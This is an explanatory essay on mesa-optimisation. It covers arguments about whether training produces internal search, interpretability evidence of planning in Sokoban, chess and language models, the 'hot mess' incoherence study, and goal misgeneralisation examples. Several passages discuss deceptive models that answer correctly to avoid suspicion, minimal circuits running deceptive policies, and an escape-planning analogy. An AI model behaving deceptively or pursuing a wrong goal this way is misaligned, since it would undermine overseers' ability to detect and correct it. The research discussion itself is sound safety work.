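An August 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, makes the main case against this argument. "Short" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores running time. The essay's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is useless for long lists. Human programmers like short code because it saves them time. Deep learning instead starts with fixed limits on computation and memory, which in the essay's example are at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training selects for weights that perform best within those limits, so any computation used to compare candidates could have gone to a better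 set of habits.

The essay makes an exception for randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcuts for habits to exploit, so search has little disadvantage and a preference for simplicity could favour it. Evolution is another exception, because limited DNA forces it to store the plan for a brain compactly. Hubinger and colleagues had already made this point, calling this constraint an information funnel, which gradient descent lacks. This weakens the analogy between evolution and training, since the pressure for compactness that may have favoured searching brains is much weaker in ordinary deep learning.

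In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argued that gradient descent indirectly favours short programs, because simple behaviours correspond to more possible weight settings and training from a random starting point is therefore more likely to produce them. The author replied that training favours functions that are small by a mathematical measure called a norm, which is different from having a short description. They did not settle the question.

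Part of the dispute is about the word "search". The essay uses it only for what Demski calls selection. John Wentworth, who defends the compression argument, uses it for any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People solving a hard problem spend most of their time on sub-problems and analogies, and may consider only a few dozen complete solutions. Wentworth counts this as a powerful kind of search, though it hardly fits the essay's definition. Even if the essay is right that training rarely produces networks that check thousands of options, training could still produce a general problem-solver of Wentworth's kind, which could pursue an objective that nobody chose. The essay accepts something close to this, since it says its argument doesn't rule out learned control.

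### Getting there by small steps

Gradient descent can produce a search algorithm only if there is a path to one through the possible networks, with performance improving along almost all of it. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. A planner needs a part that proposes actions, a part that predicts their results, and a part that scores and compares the predictions. If none of these helps until the others are in place, training does not favour building the first one. A set of habits is much easier to learn, because each new habit can lower the loss on its own. But some components of a planner may also be useful separately. A network that can tell good chess positions from bad ones will play better even if it never looks ahead, and it will already have one of the parts a search needs.

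A network's capacity can also make search more or less likely to emerge from training. A table that stores the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser. A large, flexible network has more chance of containing one because it can carry out many kinds of computation. But a small network can't store many separate rules, so training has to find compact policies, and search may be one of them. A reader of the online version suspected that if a network did appear to be performing tree search, a larger one trained in the same way might not.

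Memory has a clearer effect. A network that must answer after a fixed number of steps has little time to compare alternatives. If it can save intermediate results and return to them, it can work for longer. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back gets extra working time in much the same way. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues also considered networks that carry information between episodes, which they described as completely hypothetical. Language-model agents now do something similar when they save notes to a file and read them in a later session, although this memory is outside the network.

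Engineers can also reduce the need for learned search by writing a tree search into the program by hand. The network then only has to supply the judgements that guide that search, so learning a second one would improve performance less. Programmers also know where the objective is and can try to shape it. But the objective may still be wrong, and the network may still learn additional search.

### Learning to predict people

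People plan and pursue goals, so a system that predicts them may have to represent planning in some form. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network capable of reasoning about optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimising. This could happen even when nobody asked for a model of human behaviour, because people produced much of the data that networks learn from.

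A reader tested the claim by replacing "optimisation" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesise. A system that can reason about arithmetic may be able to do sums, but it might use quite different machinery for the two. Optimisation might be more like arithmetic, since both are computations, but representing someone else's planning is still different from planning.

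Another commenter distinguished two ideas that the paper treats as one: that the network contains a model of human reasoning and uses it, and that the network itself becomes a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to produce human-like output. The second would make the whole network a mesa-optimiser, to the extent that such a reasoner is an optimiser. The commenter thought it plausible for tasks such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases, but called the argument "pretty speculative". Of the pressures in the 2019 paper, this one seems to have the least support.

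### Time penalties and the smallest circuit

Simplicity may favour search, but a penalty on running time should discourage it. Search takes computation every time the network runs, so the penalty should favour networks that store the results of searching instead. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured a strong version of this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. Their conjecture is that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser.

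Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already raised the related question of whether a strong enough penalty on computation might eliminate deception. A deceptive model has to use some computation to check whether it is still in training, and a smaller circuit could leave out the check and simply do the task.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that it might not. His argument depends on tasks that involve learning, such as "classify this image according to this training data":

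1. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, in which the starting state determines which of the original tasks the circuit faces.
4. The condition for doing well on the large task is the same as the condition for doing well on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.
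5. The smallest circuit for the large task therefore behaves deceptively whenever it starts in the bad part.

A fast method of finding policies may still find slow ones, so a penalty on the outer circuit doesn't automatically apply to the policies it finds.

This result is conditional, and one commenter noticed that the proof doesn't rely on the circuit doing any search or on any property of deception. The proof shows that the question about a set of tasks is equivalent to the question about a single task. Hubinger agreed that it was more general than he had presented it, and said that the story about search was meant to make the assumptions plausible.

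The argument depends on whether its assumptions are true. Critics replied that people use machine learning when they don't know how to write the answer down, and that a circuit with the answer built in would be faster. Hubinger responded that a table of answers grows with every new task while a learning algorithm doesn't, so the table eventually becomes less efficient. For finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, for example, he would be surprised if something like gradient descent were not the fastest method. One critic accepted that a table would do worse on an infinite set of problems, but still expected good heuristics to be faster than learning.

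The first step of the argument is enough to refute the conjecture about mesa-optimisers if the circuit it describes exists. A minimal circuit that searches for a policy scoring well on some data, and then runs that policy, is already a mesa-optimiser, whether or not the policy is deceptive. But the argument assumes that such a circuit exists and doesn't construct one. The practical consequences are limited in any case. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* points out that ordinary training doesn't look for minimal circuits. It keeps the amount of computation fixed, so it doesn't favour networks that use fewer steps.

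### How far habits can go

The most general objection is that good performance may never require search. In the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one critic argued that with enough capacity and training, a very large bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero combines a trained network with a hand-written tree search, and the critic expected the network to remain strong without the search. Another participant believed that the network alone would play at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that it might be doing some search internally.

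A third person invented a game in which habits seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no usable pattern. After ten turns, the first bit of the final hash decides the winner. A program can easily search all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to play from a given start, but there seems to be no rule of thumb for choosing a good move. The critic replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic".

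The game shows that some tasks reward search, but this doesn't mean that training will produce it. Gradient descent may fail to reach a useful algorithm, or may first find another that does nearly as well. Training may also produce a system whose objective and abilities are mixed together. The same critic doubted that advanced systems would keep the two separate, since humans don't seem to. People often don't know exactly what they want, and change their minds about it. A system like that could be very capable without having a single mesa-objective to identify.

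### Theorems about world models

Theoretical work since 2025 bears on one part of the 2019 argument, the objection that search is useless without good predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is a robot that has some unknown probability of opening a stiff door on each attempt. Before making 50 attempts, it must commit to either "at most k openings" or "more than k", and the researcher repeats the question for every k. If a competent robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around k = 35, the probability must be about 0.7.

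For a transition with true probability p, the error in the recovered estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its greatest failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For p = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

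The theorem covers agents that act predictably and can observe their whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions and weakened the requirement of generality. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, used bets to replace a guarantee for every goal with one for average performance. If one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w falls short of the best score by a fraction 2w/3. An agent that falls short by at most 2% therefore picks the worse option at most 3% of the time, so it can tell which option is better.

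These results imply that an agent competent at varied, long tasks already has the predictive information a planner would need. Training may therefore have less left to build to produce search, and f(x) may be lower than critics feared. Nayebi's finding that the structure an agent must have depends on its tasks also fits the 2019 paper's emphasis on variety.

But none of the theorems shows that an agent uses its information to compare plans. Richens and colleagues prove their result for any architecture, since it depends only on which actions the agent chooses for which goals. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and a researcher could extract an accurate world model from it, even though looking up an action involves no comparison of alternatives. The theorems also don't establish how many resources a network would need for search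 compared with habits that do the same job, and the toy model's results depend on that difference.

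## Evidence of search inside trained networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to tell search from habit, and they have now done so with puzzle-playing agents, a chess network and several language models. The implications of each result for unintended optimisation depend on whether the network searches in the narrow sense, whether its designers intended or allowed for that, and whether its objective extends beyond the task.

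### Reading a plan, then changing it

When a network processes an input, every unit computes a number called its activation. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with each input, so any plan for the current situation has to be in the activations. Researchers usually test for such a plan in two steps.

The researchers first train a probe, a very simple model that predicts an agent's future behaviour from its activations. Suppose an agent turns left at a fork in some games and right in others. The researchers record its activations ten steps before the fork in thousands of games, fit the probe to most of these records, and check its predictions on the rest. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information about the turn.

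But a powerful enough probe could solve the maze itself, because the activations also describe the board. Researchers guard against this by using linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, and by training comparison probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even a probe that outperforms the comparison probes might detect information that the network doesn't use.

In the second step, the researchers alter the activations until the probe reads "right" instead of "left", then let the network continue. If the agent turns right, those activations helped cause its choice. A random change of the same size serves as a control, because any large disturbance can affect behaviour.

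A network could pass both tests without searching, by forming a single plan out of habit, storing it and following it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes planning from search. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. To demonstrate search, a researcher has to find the alternative plans and whatever the network uses to rank them.

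### Planning in Sokoban

Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called the DRC to play it. "Model-free" means that the agent had no simulator or built-in planning procedure and learned from reward alone. It still rivalled agents with built-in planners, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but a large set of heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

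Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to examine the activations of such an agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet both did far better than probes that used the raw board.

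Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the network replaced a short route that wouldn't work with a longer one that would. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Across 1,000 games, the routes they decoded matched the agent's later moves better as the extra rounds went on.

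For the second step, they built levels with a short solution and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one by changing its activations:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of activations at a square, and w is the list of weights the probe uses to recognise "never" or a particular direction. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They did this for the agent's own route in 200 levels and for a box's route in another 200. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

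| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box test in layer 3 gives the clearest result, because random changes almost never worked there. In the tests on the agent's own route, random changes succeeded about 30% of the time, and some random vectors did much better than others.

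Early in training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time the probes could first read its plans well. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a plan improved.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on their own DRC network, using harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they altered the activations the probe read, the box went in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them. Their probe for the agent's own movements shows why it is necessary to alter activations as well as test predictions. It predicted the movements fairly well, scoring 72.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but altering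 the activations it read had the intended effect only 7.1% of the time.

The agent also often walked in circles before making a push that it couldn't undo. It lost 0.1 points for each step but earned 10 for finishing a level, and its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. Training had apparently rewarded the loops because they gave the agent more time to compute. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and waiting helped most on levels with long solutions.

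Even so, they did not find search as they had defined it. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once or assigned a value to each. Extra time also did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They reported this conclusion with low confidence because the network might rank plans by a measure they hadn't tested.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plan. Its memory consists of 96 grids of activations, each laid out like the board, and 59 of them store future moves. Erasing what those 59 had stored cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The difference isn't just a matter of numbers, since erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The weights carry out roughly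 this procedure:

1. The network marks short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends each segment square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and turns only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where segments conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the others.

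Four other networks the researchers trained separately had the same kind of weights. Multiplying the weights for step 2 by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Of the networks in this section, this one comes closest to running an internal search that nobody programmed. Its path segments are partial candidates, and it discards some of them. But activation strength determines which segment is kept, and the published analysis doesn't identify a separate score for plan quality. The network easily meets Demski and Garrabrant's looser test, which is whether a system does significant work to find a good solution, but it is a borderline case under the narrow definition.

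Nobody programmed the DRC to plan, but Guez and colleagues were interested in planning and chose a setup suited to it, with a game full of traps and a network that computes several times before each move. The plans that researchers have decoded concern only the boxes and targets on the current board, and the agent walks in circles only as a way of solving the level.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a trained network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer keeps separate activations for each position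 in its input, in this case each of the 64 squares, and moves information between positions through components called attention heads.

Jenner and colleagues expected to find look-ahead in positions where simple rules fail, so they selected about 22,500 puzzles from a set of 900,000 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each solution includes at least Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move. They then ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run.

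The square where Leela's next move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from this square, the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, replacing the activations of the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

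One attention head often carries information from the landing square of the next move to the landing square of the immediate move. This link is one number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention heads, yet setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow how knights, bishops and rooks move. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using information about the next move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses such heads to work out what the piece could do from that square. A probe identified the next move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

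These results give some support to the suspicion, raised in the debate about AlphaZero, that a chess network without its tree search might still do something similar internally. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that the network handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one possible sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead varied greatly with the position. Handling several sequences would give the network the alternatives that a search needs, but not a ranking of them.

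Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and something else overrides it. It concludes in its subtitle that learned priors override look-ahead. If so, finding a planning mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

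The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games in which an earlier network, combined with a tree search, had chosen the moves. Its designers therefore trained it to match the results of a search in a single pass. Nobody specified how it should do so, but look-ahead is an unsurprising result. The objective of that look-ahead, as far as anyone has measured it, is to find a good move on the board.

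### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers do it by running an optimiser of their own. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item is the previous one multiplied by a hidden, fixed matrix, which the network has to infer from the items it has received so far.

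Let Φ be a guess at the rule, and let s₁, s₂, … be the items. The squared error of the guess on the sequence up to item t is

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖², summed over i from 1 to t − 1

Starting from a guess Φ₀, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ − η ∇L_t(Φ₀) = Φ₀ + η Σ (s_{i+1} − Φ₀ s_i) s_iᵀ

The prediction for the next item is then

Φ₁ s_t = Φ₀ s_t + η Σ (s_{i+1} − Φ₀ s_i)(s_i · s_t)

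An attention head can do the kind of calculation in the last line. The product s_i · s_t measures how closely an earlier item matches the current one, and the bracket is the old guess's error on that earlier item. The head adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those from similar items, and uses the total to correct the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified "linear" attention head with suitable weights performs exactly this step.

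Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, so the hidden rule is to double. With Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the old guess gives errors of 2 and 4. The correction is 0.1 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 8) = 4, so the network would predict 4 when the right answer is 8. This is the same as changing the guess from 0 to 1. A second step of gradient descent would change the guess to 1.5 and the prediction to 6.

When the researchers trained a network with a single linear attention layer, its weights almost exactly matched this construction. Deeper networks learned a more elaborate method, which also transforms the inputs so that each step makes more progress. A formula with 16 parameters per head could replace the 3,200 in a deep linear network with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Probes predicted the next item more accurately from each successive layer, and a network with seven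 attention layers performed about as well as seven steps of the theoretical method.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned process a mesa-optimiser because it arises through training. It is an optimiser in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't fully fit the narrow definition. A single layer applies a formula without comparing candidates, much like the program that found the lowest point of a curve by algebra. Several layers that improve a guess step by step look more like search, although the objective is present only through the errors they correct.

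The training rewarded accurate prediction without specifying a method, but the researchers had chosen sequences whose rule the network had to infer from the input, so fitting a rule to each sequence was a very effective way to predict accurately. In their earlier experiments, they had trained transformers explicitly to learn from examples. The inner objective is also very limited. It measures error on the current sequence, closely matches what training selected for, and lasts only as long as the input. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an optimiser inside a network, but not that the optimiser will pursue anything in the outside world. Because they used artificial sequences of numbers, they also do not show how much of in-context learning in large language models works this way.

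### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. In one example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the second with "starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for a different word changed how the line ended. Making the same change at other points in the text had no effect.

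*What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar planning circuits in other language models. How widespread they appear depends on how researchers test for them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied rhyming couplets in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui altered the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

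*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, under which a representation of a future word must cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models passed in simple cases like this. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead by writing the line so that the rhyming word would make sense at the end.

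Haiku's features for several possible rhymes could be the candidates in a small search, but the studies don't show a model scoring alternative lines against each other. Developers didn't set out to train this kind of planning, but training a model to predict text that includes poems rewards it, since a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck. The plan researchers found covers a single line of verse.

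Language models can also search in the visible text they write before answering. Developers now train reasoning models to write out long chains of working, and some of these models try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Such search is much closer to intended optimisation, because developers reward success after long reasoning and often allocate computation for it, even if nobody chooses the exact strategy.

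### How much of a model's error is consistent?

A network can plan a line of verse or a series of pushes without having any lasting goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the more intelligent an entity is, the more of a "hot mess" it is, with behaviour less well described by a single goal. His evidence was a survey in which some respondents ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

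Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for a more objective measure. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose four models estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, twice each:

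| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| D | 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Model A makes the same mistake every time, as a system with a wrong goal might. Model B is just as inaccurate but has no consistent tendency. The numbers are invented. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related formula for probabilities.

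The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Because models usually reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had a larger random share of errors than the rest, although both groups were about equally accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share in most cases.

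The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser descending a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the larger networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect advanced AI systems to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

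Model D illustrates the main objection. It is almost perfect, but it gets the highest possible score for incoherence because its few errors are random. RobertM made this point with similar numbers in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* and asked why anyone should find such a model reassuring. A system could be extremely good at achieving its aims and still have a high score. One of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments that this would still be better, because any bad behaviour would be less consistent from one occasion to the next. In another reply, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

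RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The co-author replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that the effect of task length is very robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this effect may come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can make several look plausible, so any model's longer attempts would scatter more. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single score mixes problems with different causes and remedies.

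Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, whose state changes step by step, and that very few of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replied that very few write grammatical English either, yet training routinely produces systems that do. The co-author agreed, and said the point was that every useful property takes work. That is reasonable, but it greatly weakens the argument, because developers are putting a great deal of work into models that can pursue long tasks to the end.

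The study also can't settle whether the models search. Apart from the small transformers, which their designers trained to imitate an optimiser on a fixed function, nobody examined the models' internals for search. The scores depend on answers and actions, and a network that searches carefully could still make random errors, for instance because it samples a different line of reasoning each time, while one that follows fixed habits could make the same mistake on every attempt. The tasks had definite right answers or were brief questions about safety, so they gave little chance to observe an objective that extended beyond the task.

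RobertM complained that the study all but assumes that deceptive models don't exist. The co-author replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the model acts on its other objective during the test. A model that gives correct answers to avoid suspicion makes no errors, so it would not show up as bias.

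Hägele and colleagues themselves limit the conclusion in another way. They divide bias into two parts, which correspond roughly to failures of inner and outer alignment. They believe the outer part was negligible in their tests, where the target was a correct answer or working code. But they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is a poor measure of what people want, because a more capable model would follow the wrong objective more closely.

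## Wrong goals without internal search

A network can make the same kind of mistake every time without doing any internal search. Matthew Barnett, who wrote on a forum for AI safety researchers, proposed a game in 2019 that illustrates this. Hubinger had suggested deliberately building a mesa-optimiser to study, and Barnett wanted the simplest environment in which one might emerge and go wrong. He later used the game to argue that a system can go wrong in this way without being a mesa-optimiser.

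### Chests and keys

The agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up each key it reaches and can carry any number of them. When it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, which uses up both the key and the chest. Any key opens any chest. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys.

In the training mazes, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. With 3 keys and 12 chests, for example, the agent can open at most 3 chests, and finding keys is the hard part. If it always heads for the nearest key, it will usually run into a chest on the way to the next one, so this habit earns almost the full reward. Training therefore does little to favour an agent that looks for chests.

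The test mazes reverse the balance, with perhaps 12 keys and 3 chests. Three keys are now enough, so the agent would do best to look for chests. An agent with the key habit keeps collecting keys instead, and opens a chest only if it happens to come across one. Barnett also wanted the test mazes to be much larger than the training mazes. If the agent still found plenty of keys, its navigation skill would have carried over, and only its goal would be wrong. He also proposed comparing it with two hand-written agents, one as good as possible at collecting keys and the other at opening chests.

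A commenter expected the result to depend on how much of the maze the agent can see. An agent that sees the whole maze might learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would also work in the test. If the agent sees only the five-by-five area around it, always taking a visible key is a good policy in training, and the commenter expected the failure to be more likely.

A small feedforward network, which passes each input through its layers once, could learn the habit of collecting keys as two rules: go towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise follow the wall. It scores each possible move and makes the one with the highest score, but it doesn't predict where any move would lead or compare routes. Someone watching it would see it get past walls, walk away from chests and end up with nearly every key in the maze. They could reasonably call it a key-maximiser, and would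 predict its behaviour well by doing so, although nothing inside the network counts keys or ranks outcomes by how many keys they would bring.

### Barnett's case against the term

Barnett (2019) argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the definition in the 2019 paper excludes this network, even though its failure is the kind that people worry about in inner alignment. He also argued that the definition hardly fits humans, the supposed standard example of a mesa-optimiser. He suspected that people usually consider at most three or four options when deciding, so habit has already eliminated most alternatives before any comparison starts. He also saw little reason to think that the brain ranks those few options by an explicit objective, meaning one that someone could easily extract. He predicted that extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

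Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. (Hubinger replied that Wijk had cited a post by Paul Christiano as its source, though Wijk used it slightly differently.) The term applies when a system trained to do one thing does something else once in use, and this is so bad that its developers would rather it had failed completely. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Barnett thought this was an advantage while nobody understood the systems in question, because researchers with a wrong theory of their workings could end up looking for an objective that wasn't there.

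Wei Dai was not convinced by the argument about humans. He wrote that the people who carried out the September 11 attacks must have searched through possible plans for ones that served their objective. Barnett answered that he had in mind more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food or doing a job. He accepted that someone who listed their options with the cost of each and chose the cheapest would be optimising in the paper's sense.

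Another commenter asked how an architect should think about three prisoners. Alice spends every free moment planning to escape. Carol reads and socialises, and would leave only if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour working on an escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail, which has a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵). Alice and Bob can each work out how to make all five fail at once. For security purposes, Bob is therefore much more like Alice, even though his psychology is much more like Carol's.

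This example seriously weakens the argument Barnett used to sum up his case: humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimisers, so danger doesn't require a mesa-optimiser. If people are most dangerous during the small part of their lives when they plan, the human case suggests that search matters a great deal. The key-collecting network is a better argument for him because no period of planning explains its behaviour.

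### Three levels of worry

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, strongly agreed with Barnett, though he pointed out that Barnett had written the essay right after a conversation with him, so his agreement was not independent evidence. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers as the 2019 paper defines them. In the comments, he set out three levels at which people might worry about a trained system:

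- **Most general:** it behaves badly in new conditions, in any way at all.
- **Middle:** it behaves badly in a way that makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal, and that goal differs from the one it was trained on.
- **Most specific:** it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

An image classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow in the background would belong at the most general level. It gives wrong answers when there is no snow, but describing it as having a goal adds little. The network that collects keys belongs at the middle level. An agent that compares routes to red objects, as in the earlier maze example, would belong at the most specific level if it also had an explicit model of the maze.

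Shah worried about the middle level, which covers systems that pursue a wrong goal whether or not they use explicit search. He thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about explicit search, and he wanted them to test their proposed solutions against this broader class. For example, a method that locates and reads a stored objective might not work on a system that has none. He didn't require solutions to work at the most general level, because he expected that most would not.

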